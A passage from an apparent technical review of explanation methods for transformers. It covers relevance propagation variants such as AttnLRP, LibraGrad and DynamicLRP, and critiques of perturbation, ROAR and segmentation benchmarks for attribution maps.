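| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 |

One weight per head evidently isn't enough to separate classes, since GMAR behaves just like rollout. DAP is much more sensitive to the class, but its sensitivity is close to that of Grad-CAM, which supplies its weights. When Jo and colleagues applied the Grad-CAM weights only once, to the finished rollout map, class sensitivity was 0.252, nearly the same as with weights in every block. As with Guided Grad-CAM, most of DAP's benefit seems to come from the coarse Grad-CAM map. LeGrad, which aggregates gradients with respect to the attention maps, does about as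 well as DAP on deletion and insertion.

Transformer Attribution was designed to be class-specific, and its very low class sensitivity is weak evidence that it isn't. The measure compares the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. For a picture of one dog, the second class is often another breed of dog, so the two maps should be similar. Pictures with two different objects are a fairer test, and in those the method produced different maps for the two objects.

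The relative ranking of Grad-CAM and Transformer Attribution is harder to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which Grad-CAM was far behind. One likely reason is that "Grad-CAM" has no fixed meaning for transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how papers use the term, describes methods that multiply an attention map directly by its gradient, which is closer to GAE than to the original Grad-CAM. The audit could not determine which heads or what kind of attention one of these methods used.

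Skip connections have been studied less than attention. Rollout assigns them half of the information flow in every block. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, estimate the split from the data. Their method, GradSkip, adds up the size of gradient × activation for a block's output and for its input, then divides the relevance between attention and the skip connection in proportion to the two sums. It also gives more weight to heads with large gradients and to heads that concentrate on a few patches.

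On 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ViT-Base, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.45 for GradSkip and 0.29 for Transformer Attribution. GradSkip also needed less than a fifth of the computation. But the improvement depends heavily on GradSkip's settings. Weighting heads by gradients alone lowered the difference to 0.35, and keeping the heads with weak gradients lowered it to 0.37. Buratti and colleagues chose the settings on the same model and validation set.

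If a block passes its input on unchanged, all the relevance should take the skip connection. But the two sums are then equal, so the measured split's formula, as printed, gives each path half, as rollout does. GradSkip also ignores the sign of the gradients. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, ignoring the sign removed the difference between classes, and a test with one class per picture wouldn't reveal such a loss.

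Explanation methods for cross-attention remain less developed than those for self-attention. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews models that combine several kinds of input and reports that attention-based explanations are the most common, but most cover only self-attention.

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) extends the positive product of gradient and attention to models that control robots. These models start from a random sequence of movements and refine it over several steps. At each step, the movements attend to the camera images and the instruction. GRAF-VLA computes a separate map for every step, normalises each one and averages them. It then combines the result with a map from the self-attention layers.

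To test the maps, Agrawal and colleagues hid or kept selected parts of the camera images while a simulated robot carried out its task. On the Meta-World tasks, GRAF-VLA did better than a baseline that averages raw attention, until so much of the image was hidden or kept that the methods no longer differed. On the LIBERO tasks, it beat the baseline only when more than half of the image patches remained visible.

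## Can one modified backward pass replace the two signals?

Transformer Attribution and GAE keep two quantities for every attention map, a gradient and either a relevance or an attention weight. In a ReLU network without biases, there would be no need for both, because gradient × input already equals LRP-0. One backward pass then gives a map that is signed, class-specific and conservative. Transformers contain operations that break this equivalence. Instead of computing a second signal, you can change the derivatives of those few operations and leave the rest of the backward pass alone. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as

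$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}f(x),$$

where the tilde marks a gradient computed with modified local derivatives. The forward pass stays the same, so the prediction doesn't change.

### Where conservation breaks

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) looked for the operations responsible. The group included Grégoire Montavon, first author of deep Taylor decomposition, and Lior Wolf, co-author of AGF and both transformer hybrids. For each component, they checked whether the gradient × input scores of its inputs add up to the same total as those of its outputs. They found that the totals do not match for layer normalization or attention.

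Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides them by their standard deviation. If you double all the activations, the output stays the same, so the slope in that direction is zero and the gradient × input scores cancel. With a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, Ali and colleagues obtain

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

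For a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total relevance survives.

The problem appears in a simplified layer that divides each activation by the length of the whole vector. For the input $(3,4)$, the length is 5 and the first output is 0.6. The gradient × input scores for that output are 0.384 for the first input and −0.384 for the second. The second score is negative only because raising the second input would increase the divisor.

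Attention has the opposite problem. An attention head multiplies values by weights, and both depend on the tokens. Gradient × input assigns the full output to the values, then adds the effect of the tokens on the weights:

$$\sum R_{\text{in}}=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Here $y_j$ is the output at position $j$, $q$ stands for the matching scores that go into the softmax, and the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The factor of 2 appears because each score is a product of a query and a key.

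Suppose a head's matching scores for two tokens are 1.10 and 0, which produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 0, the head's output is 3. The covariance between the matching scores and the values under these weights is 0.82, and the gradient × input scores add up to 4.65, which exceeds the output by about twice the covariance. This extra term can give a head too much or too little influence on the final map, depending on its sign.

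### Treating weights and divisors as constants

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Both components then become weighted sums, so gradient × input follows the LRP-0 rule through them. In the two examples, the first input gets all the relevance, 0.6 in one case and 3 in the other. In code, each component needs one extra command to stop the software from differentiating the fixed quantity.

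Ali and colleagues tested this on seven text datasets, including film reviews (SST-2), a set of molecules (BACE), and handwritten digits cut into irregular patches (MNIST). Their activation test starts from an empty input and adds the parts ranked most relevant first, so a better ranking gives a larger area under the curve of the correct class's probability.

| Method | SST-2 | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
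| GAE | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Constant LayerNorm divisor | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

The full method beats GAE on all nine datasets, and plain gradient × input beats it on six. Almost all of the full method's improvement over gradient × input comes from the change to LayerNorm's backward pass. On the digits, gradient × input left little to improve even though the sum of its scores was almost anticorrelated with the network's output, so violating conservation doesn't always spoil the ranking of the inputs.

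A second test removes the parts with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures how much the logits change. The full method again beats GAE everywhere, but this test favours signed maps. GAE gives low scores to evidence against a class, so the test removes that evidence early and the logits change.

Holding the attention weights constant also means that queries and keys get no relevance, so the map shows which tokens supplied information but not why the head attended to them.

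### Going through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. When two quantities multiply, each gets half of the relevance. In the example, the head's relevance of 3 splits into 1.5 for the values and 1.5 for the weights. The half that reaches the weights then passes through the softmax, using a first-order expansion at the actual input:

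$$R_i^{\text{in}}=q_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Big),$$

where $q_i$ is a matching score and $s_i$ the resulting weight. The first token's score gets $1.10\times(1.5-0.75\times1.5)=0.41$, which divides equally between the query and the key. The second token's score gets zero.

The remaining 1.09 disappears. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/N$ even when all the scores are zero. They treat this as a hidden bias that should absorb some relevance. Earlier versions of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance, which can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step down then divides by that zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, such rules gave tokens relevances of around $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's were at most 4 in absolute value. The comparison therefore leaves out the LRP rules behind Transformer Attribution.

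AttnLRP treats LayerNorm practically the same way as Ali and colleagues do. It passes all the relevance through functions such as GELU, which turn one number into another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method had no such rule for these functions and used LRP only inside the attention blocks.

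Achtibat and colleagues measure faithfulness by removing parts in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and taking the area between the two curves. A larger area means greater faithfulness. The language model is LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ViT-Base, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
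| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP leads for different reasons on the two models. On the vision transformer, most of the lead comes from switching the linear layers to the gamma rule, which boosts positive contributions. Propagating relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13. The language model doesn't need the gamma rule because its maps have little visible noise, and on that model AttnLRP clearly improves on treating the attention weights as constant.

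The gap is largest on Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that uses additional softmax functions to choose between sub-networks. In a question-answering test, the token ranked most relevant was inside the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP, 91% with GAE and 50% with constant attention weights. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the figures were 94%, 94% and 91%. The hybrid therefore competes better on text than on ImageNet, at least at finding the single most important token.

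### Rebalancing the gradients

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, derive similar rules from gradients, starting with FullGrad's decomposition, in which the input and bias terms add up to the output. The decomposition holds for ordinary convolutional networks but fails when a network multiplies or divides two quantities that both depend on the input. If each quantity satisfies the decomposition, the terms for their product add up to twice its value, and the terms for their quotient add up to zero.

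LibraGrad corrects this either by halving the gradient along both branches of a product or by stopping it along one. For attention and LayerNorm, it stops the gradient, which gives the same derivatives as the method of Ali and colleagues. It treats GELU as the input multiplied by a gate and holds the gate constant. In SwiGLU layers, where two branches are multiplied together, it halves the gradient along each.

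Because LibraGrad changes only the gradients, it works with any gradient method, including the hybrids. Mehri and colleagues tried it on several families of vision model. The averages below cover the six large or specialised models on which GAE could run. A higher deletion score means that accuracy falls faster as the most relevant parts are removed, and the segmentation score measures agreement with object outlines. FullGrad+ extends FullGrad by also summing the gradient × activation maps from every layer.

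| Method | Deletion, original | Deletion, with LibraGrad | Segmentation, original | Segmentation, with LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 29.1 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 57.4 |
| GAE | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.1 | 62.6 | 44.4 | 70.6 |
| AttnLRP | 42.0 | – | 52.8 | – |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that special combinations of gradients and attention are unnecessary once gradients flow properly. The FullGrad+ results support this, but the corrected gradient at the input alone still does worse than GAE on deletion. The best results come from adding maps from deep and shallow layers, as LayerCAM also does. So one backward pass can replace the second signal, but reading its signal at more than one depth seems to help. With LibraGrad applied to both, GAE still has a higher segmentation score than FullGrad+ on three of the six models.

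An ablation on one of the models, EVA2-S, again shows that LayerNorm is the main problem. The deletion score is 71.7 with all the corrections, 65.2 without the attention correction, 49.9 without the LayerNorm correction and 48.0 with no corrections. The gates in the activation functions hardly matter.

AttnLRP does much worse against GAE here than in its own paper. Its dependence on the gamma setting may explain this, since the constant-attention version with the epsilon rule was no better than GAE on ViT-Base. Achtibat and colleagues themselves list the need to tune gamma for vision transformers as a limitation.

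### The backward pass as a game

Two methods from 2026 keep the attention weights constant and change other parts of the calculation. DAVE, by Wróbel and colleagues, targets the grid pattern that square patches leave on the maps of vision transformers. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, DAVE holds the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics fixed and averages the maps over transformed copies of the image.

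*Playing the Network Backward* describes the backward pass as a game between two players. The game starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time, with the player whose turn it is choosing the next neuron. When the chosen connection has a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A pixel's score is the total weight of the paths that end there on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that end there on the second player's turn. The best strategies give the gradient under one set of rules, and under another they give the alpha-beta rule with the logit as a scaling factor.

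The benefit of this view is that you can vary the strategies. To get the alpha-beta rule, players choose among contributions of the same sign in proportion to their size. A temperature $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

$$\pi_i\propto |z_i|^{1/\tau}.$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates the map on the strongest paths. For example, contributions of 2 and 1 receive two thirds and one third of the relevance at $\tau=1$, but 80% and 20% at $\tau=0.5$. Another setting reduces the influence of tokens whose attention scores are sensitive to noise.

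The experiments compare methods on ViT-Base using 565 ImageNet images. Localization measures how much of the attribution map falls on the object, and pixel flipping removes the first 20% of pixels in order of relevance.

| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| GAE | 0.533 | 7.62 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.615 | 7.60 |
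| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game, plain alpha-beta rule | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Game, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 |

AttnLRP beats both hybrids on both measures. The tuned game has the best localization, ahead of DAVE too, but loses much of the alpha-beta rule's advantage in pixel flipping. Sharper maps can exclude parts of the background that the network used. Passing ordinary gradients through the whole attention block instead of holding the weights constant lowered localization from 0.711 to 0.624.

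The methods rank differently on PASCAL VOC, where pictures often contain several kinds of object. The tuned game still leads with 0.459, but the best earlier method is now Transformer Attribution, with 0.413. This may be because its use of class gradients in every block helps to separate objects, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### Does class-insensitivity return?

In a hybrid, the gradient acts as a class filter at every layer. A modified backward pass has no separate filter. It introduces the class only once, at the output, and must preserve that information through every step down to the input.

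Signed rules such as LRP-0 can carry it. The difficulty is noise, and the gamma rule reduces noise by moving toward positive-only propagation. For a neuron with a positive total, it passes down

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}\big(z_{i'j}+\gamma z_{i'j}^+\big)}\,R_j .$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows the rule approaches the z+ rule. The small network shows the effect on its two classes:

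| $\gamma$ | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(8,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 3)$ |
| 0.05 | $(7.94,\ 1.06)$ | $(0.24,\ 2.76)$ |
| 1 | $(7.43,\ 1.57)$ | $(1.52,\ 1.48)$ |
| Infinite (z+) | $(7,\ 2)$ | $(2,\ 1)$ |

At $\gamma=1$, $x_1$ already scores slightly higher than $x_2$ for both classes. Class-insensitivity gradually returns as the rule discounts negative contributions. If every layer used the z+ rule, the rank-1 argument of Sixt and colleagues would apply. Constant attention weights don't prevent this, since they are non-negative and the same for every class. Skip connections and patches that exchange little information should slow the convergence to rank 1.

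The settings for vision transformers stay far from this extreme in most layers. The version of AttnLRP that *Playing the Network Backward* selected for ViT-Base uses a gamma of 0.05 in the linear layers and 0.25 in the convolutional layer. ViT's only convolutional layer turns patches into tokens at the bottom of the network. The backward pass reaches it last, so a strong preference for positive contributions there affects the detail inside each patch but can't mix up the classes in higher layers. The mixed rules for convolutional networks similarly keep signed relevance near the output.

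There is little experimental evidence on this question. When *Playing the Network Backward* replaced all the learned weights of ViT-Base with random ones, the plain alpha-beta map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of any method. This suggests that the map depends mostly on the image, but the test doesn't compare classes, and Binder and colleagues' objections to weight randomization apply. Mehri and colleagues do compare classes, but only by showing maps for pictures with two kinds of animal.

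### One set of rules for every architecture

Relevance propagation has been hard to use in practice partly because each new kind of layer needs its own code. AttnLRP's software, for example, includes a modified copy of every model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for elementary operations such as addition and multiplication. Its system, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps for computing gradients.

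This record doesn't always contain the values LRP needs. The derivative of $a+b$ with respect to either input is 1, so the software doesn't need to store $a$ and $b$, but a relevance rule uses both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the network until it finds a stored activation from which it can recompute the missing value, then completes the postponed step.

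DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention. Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models. On ViT-Base, the area between the two perturbation curves was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used more memory. On VGG-16, the area was 1.77 for DynamicLRP and 1.69 for an established LRP library.

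A method that works on single operations still needs good rules. For additions, DynamicLRP divides relevance in proportion to absolute values. This is stable, but it discards the signs at every skip connection, where they could help to separate classes. How the code groups operations can also matter. Under AttnLRP's rule for products, three numbers multiplied in one step each get a third of the relevance. If the code multiplies them two at a time, they get a half, a quarter and a quarter.

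*Revisiting LRP* identifies another gap in earlier LRP methods for transformers. They ignore the positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the sequence, so they lose the relevance that belongs to position and conservation fails again.

### Explaining the difference between two outputs

A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and many of these logits rise together in a given context. An attribution map for one token therefore mostly shows what the likely tokens have in common. Starting the backward pass from the difference between two logits removes the part they share.

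The map for the difference between two logits exactly equals the difference between their maps if the modified backward pass is linear in its starting point, as it is with LRP-0 and constant attention weights. In the small network, $A-B=2h_2$, because $h_1$ contributes equally to both logits and cancels. The map is $(8,1)-(0,3)=(8,-2)$, whose entries sum to 6, the difference between the logits. It shows that $x_1$ favours A and $x_2$ favours B, without a separate gradient to filter the classes.

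Ali and colleagues used such a difference to look for bias in DistilBERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly toward "positive", while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed it toward "negative". They consider the method less prone to confounding than counting how often names appear in positive reviews, because it scores each name separately from the words around it.

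*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks. The method finds the first token at which a model goes wrong, pairs it with an alternative that would have led to a correct answer, and uses AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. In one case, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 model was told to write without commas but used one. In its attribution map, the word "commas" in the instruction had no weight against the error, whereas in the map for the 4-billion-parameter version, the same word counted clearly against it.

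Finding a suitable pair of tokens is the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues found one for 41% of the failures in mathematics and for about a fifth or fewer on the other three benchmarks, which cover instructions, coding and multi-step tasks. On those three, the map alone showed a recognisable pattern in most of the usable cases, and usually the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. Two of the researchers identified these patterns by inspecting the maps, so the finding depends partly on what they expected to see. Masking provides firmer evidence, because hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from its error.

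Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. After "$(1.0175)^{20}\approx 1.4$", the small Qwen3 model predicted the digit 0 instead of the correct 1. The model miscalculated a power, so the error can't be attributed to any token in the prompt. Tan and colleagues expect such cases to require tracing individual neurons.

AttnLRP can do this in principle, because the same backward pass gives every internal neuron a relevance, whereas GAE scores only connections between tokens. Achtibat and colleagues had the language model Phi-1.5 complete "Ice bears live in the", and it answered "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responds to text about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that the bears live in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons influence the output in the expected direction, but one example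 doesn't show how often the ranking is right.

Relevance can also be used to steer a model while it is running. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use it to make models less likely to describe objects that aren't in an image. At each generated token, they adjust the keys and values so that AttnLRP assigns more relevance to the image, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of objects in the image that the captions mentioned also fell slightly, from 75.2% to 72%.

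## How much do perturbation and segmentation tests prove?

Most of the evidence for hybrid methods comes from perturbation and segmentation tests, in which the methods' scores often differ by only a point or two. How much such a difference means depends on what else can change the scores.

### Damage from the mask itself

Perturbation tests assume that accuracy falls because the image has lost information, but it can also fall because the network was not trained on masked pictures. To separate the two effects, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on masked ones, but new networks trained on masked pictures reached 63.53%. The surviving pixels still held most of the information,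 so more than four fifths of the original fall came from the unfamiliar mask. The AUCs that Chefer and colleagues report are also computed partly on pictures with up to 90% of their pixels masked.

The mask does not affect every method equally, because its shape depends on the attribution map. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in pixel-flipping to the isolated pixels that removal leaves behind. With a noisy gradient map, the removed pixels are scattered across the whole image, while with a coarse map they form a few solid regions. Scattering should improve a map's score in the positive test and worsen it in the negative one, which may explain part of the large gap between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM in the negative test. Rollout, GAE and Transformer Attribution all rank the same patches, so this problem affects comparisons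 among them less.

The fill colour also affects the result. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of filling segments of a picture. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than filling every segment with the same colour, especially when the segments were small. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) defends pixel-flipping but fills the gaps by inpainting, to avoid visible artefacts. Even then, removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first but later stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which a small change to the input causes a wrong output, and reports no such effect with LRP.

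The order of removal can also change the ranking, as it did for GAE and Transformer Attribution on ViT-Base.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to prevent a network's unfamiliarity with masked images from affecting the comparison. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified training images. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly on the modified test images.

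One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. The inputs were removed in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones started being removed.

ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels. On three image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. All three methods had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. Averaging noisy gradients with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues tested neither LRP nor a hybrid, so their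 results cast doubt on the kind of test used to support the hybrids but don't show how the hybrids would score on ROAR.

ROAR is also limited because it scores a map with a new network, which may learn to rely on different evidence from the network that produced the map. If a bird's surroundings also indicate its species, a map that correctly marks the bird can get a poor score.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the class is "left" or "right", depending on an object's position. Masking the pixels that a good map marks as important hides the object, but the retrained network can still predict the class from the position of the mask. Accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly. The paper's alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD),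 fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. It needs no retraining and gives more consistent rankings across removal orders.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favor blurry maps. In a ROAR test on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing a fine-grained map raised its performance to about Grad-CAM's level. These results complicate any comparison between a pixel-level map and an enlarged 14-by-14 grid.

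### Removing one patch at a time

Another procedure changes the image less and fine-tunes the network to handle the change. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into 16 patches, remove one at a time, and record how far the true class's logit falls. A map's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the map's total attribution in each patch. Before testing, they fine-tune the network on a set of images, half of which have one random patch missing. The mask doesn't depend on the map or the image, so it can't reveal the class, and the same network can be used to test every attribution method. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.12% to 76.92%.

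The columns below use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. Higher is better.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Many patches removed, original network | One patch removed, original network | One patch removed, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| LayerCAM | 0.523 | 0.302 | 0.192 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
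| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Gradient × input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM's large lead in the usual perturbation test disappears once the network has been fine-tuned on images with missing patches. After fine-tuning, the choice of fill for those patches also has almost no effect on the rankings. Rankings with random and blurred fill had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, respectively, with the ranking from the original fill.

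On ViT-B/16, the method from Chefer and colleagues' code, apparently Transformer Attribution, tied with Integrated Gradients for first place, while rollout ranked in the middle. This is the best independent perturbation result for a hybrid because the test doesn't rely on heavily masked images. However, the test doesn't measure fine detail, since each patch is 56 pixels wide. When Hesse and colleagues used 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

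### From the predicted class to the target class

A better score with true-class maps than with predicted-class maps is only a rough sign of class-specificity. The two maps are identical when the network classifies a picture correctly, so the whole gain comes from pictures it misclassifies.

Transformer Attribution gained 0.88 points on the negative test. Hesse and colleagues' ViT-B/16 classified 81.43% of pictures correctly before fine-tuning. At that accuracy, a gain of 0.88 points overall means about 4.7 points on the misclassified pictures.

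On pictures the network misclassifies, accuracy starts at zero. It can rise in the negative test if masking removes what misled the network and leaves the evidence for the true class. The positive test masks the most relevant pixels first, and a lower AUC is better. If the map is for the wrong predicted class, this masking removes the misleading evidence first, which may correct the error and raise the AUC. Using a map for the true class avoids this problem.

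A gain shows that the map changes with the class and tends to change in the right direction. It doesn't show that the map can separate two objects in the same picture, because many errors on ImageNet are between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. It also doesn't show which part of a hybrid method supplied the class information. A gain of zero is ambiguous too, because two maps can differ without changing the network's answers.

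Pictures with two objects test more directly whether a map depends on the class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which introduces a competing method, removes patches from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and a baseline labelled LRP scored 0.34. On PASCAL VOC pictures with two classes, rollout fell to 0.15 and the LRP baseline rose to 0.40. Rollout ignores the class, and testing on pictures with one main object evidently hides much of that disadvantage.

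### What an outline rewards

Suppose a picture has 100 patches, 40 of them on a dog, and the network recognises the dog from five patches on its head. A map that marks the whole dog has a pixel accuracy of 100%. A map that marks just those five patches gets 65%, because it misses the other 35, and a map that marks nothing gets 60%. If the network instead relied on 20 patches of grass, a map that correctly marked them would get 40%.

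These scores are backwards for judging which pixels affect the classification, but they make sense for judging which pixels belong to the class, which is AGF's stated purpose. AGF's lead on PASCAL VOC is relevant evidence for that purpose, but it doesn't show that the network used everything in the outline. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) argue in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that an object's outline may not qualify as an attribution map at all.

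The threshold can change a score even when the ranking of the patches stays the same. If a map gives the five head patches a value of 10, the rest of the dog 1 and the background 0, the mean is 0.85. Thresholding at the mean then marks the whole dog, and pixel accuracy is 100%. If the head patches have a value of 20 instead, the mean rises to 1.35, only the head exceeds it, and accuracy falls to 65%. Average precision depends only on the ranking, so it is the same for both maps and is the safer measure when methods distribute their values differently.

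Boxes are an even looser test than outlines. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The highest point of Grad-CAM's map on Swin-B, a transformer, fell inside the object's box every time, but a random point did so 61% of the time because the boxes are large and usually central. Only 51% of the map's total value lay inside the exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. No method tested against the outlines scored above 60% on this measure for any network.

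Implementation choices can matter as much as the method. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) repeated Chefer and colleagues' segmentation test and measured a pixel accuracy of 50.79 for their LRP baseline, close to the original 51.09. With different implementation choices, taken from a later paper, the same baseline reached 66.50. That difference is much larger than Transformer Attribution's lead of about six points over rollout. The replication also ran the test on images slightly altered to disrupt the maps. Transformer Attribution still ranked first, but the order of the methods below it changed.

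### Images with known answers

Building the images yourself lets you control what a classifier can use. Domeniconi and colleagues placed coloured circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so the background did not help classifiers tell the classes apart, and their accuracy was about 99%. The researchers ran ten attribution methods on four networks and measured how closely each evaluation score tracked the similarity between the map and the true shape.

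Average drop, the loss of confidence when the network sees only the highlighted region, did worst, and the paper's own composite measure, which includes ROAD, did best. The paper repeats the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that lets experimenters remove a beak or wing and observe the effect. Average drop was again the worst, and ROAD did about as well as the composite.

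This is good evidence against average drop but weaker evidence about which pixels a network uses, because the "truth" is still the whole shape, and a classifier might recognise a triangle from one corner. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers are trustworthy only when the experimenter also builds the model by hand. The visual question-answering test of the z+ rule had a related weakness, since the maps highlighted the right object even when the network's answer was wrong.

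*Feature salience* (2026) describes another bias. If the informative part of an artificial picture also stands out visually, a method that only follows strong contrast will look accurate. This is a particular risk for positive-only relevance, which tends to follow strong activations. Logic puzzles avoid the problem because no input stands out. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), Schwenke and Atzmueller report that none of the methods they tested on such data captured all the necessary information in every case.

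### What the tests can still establish

The tests are better at exposing bad maps than at ranking good ones. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a fake map that equals 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel. On VGG-16 its average drop was 0.15%, while the best real method had 26.13%. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the fake did worse than every real method, scoring 32.87 when none of them scored above 11.59. But it beat Grad-CAM in the insertion test by 35.70 to 19.56, so a useless map can still pass one test.

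Agreement between tests with different weaknesses is therefore stronger evidence than a large lead on one test. Transformer Attribution beats rollout in the original perturbation and segmentation tests, in Hesse and colleagues' single-patch test, and in Jo and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests. Neither masked images nor object outlines can explain all of these results, because only the segmentation test relies on outlines and it doesn't mask the image. It seems fairly safe to conclude that this hybrid improves on rollout for ViT-Base.

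Whether it scores better than Grad-CAM is less certain, because Chefer and colleagues and Jo and colleagues got opposite results. Grad-CAM's ranking against rollout also varies. Grad-CAM lost in the original segmentation test but won by 0.93 to 0.64 in the box test of *Does Explainability Transfer?*.

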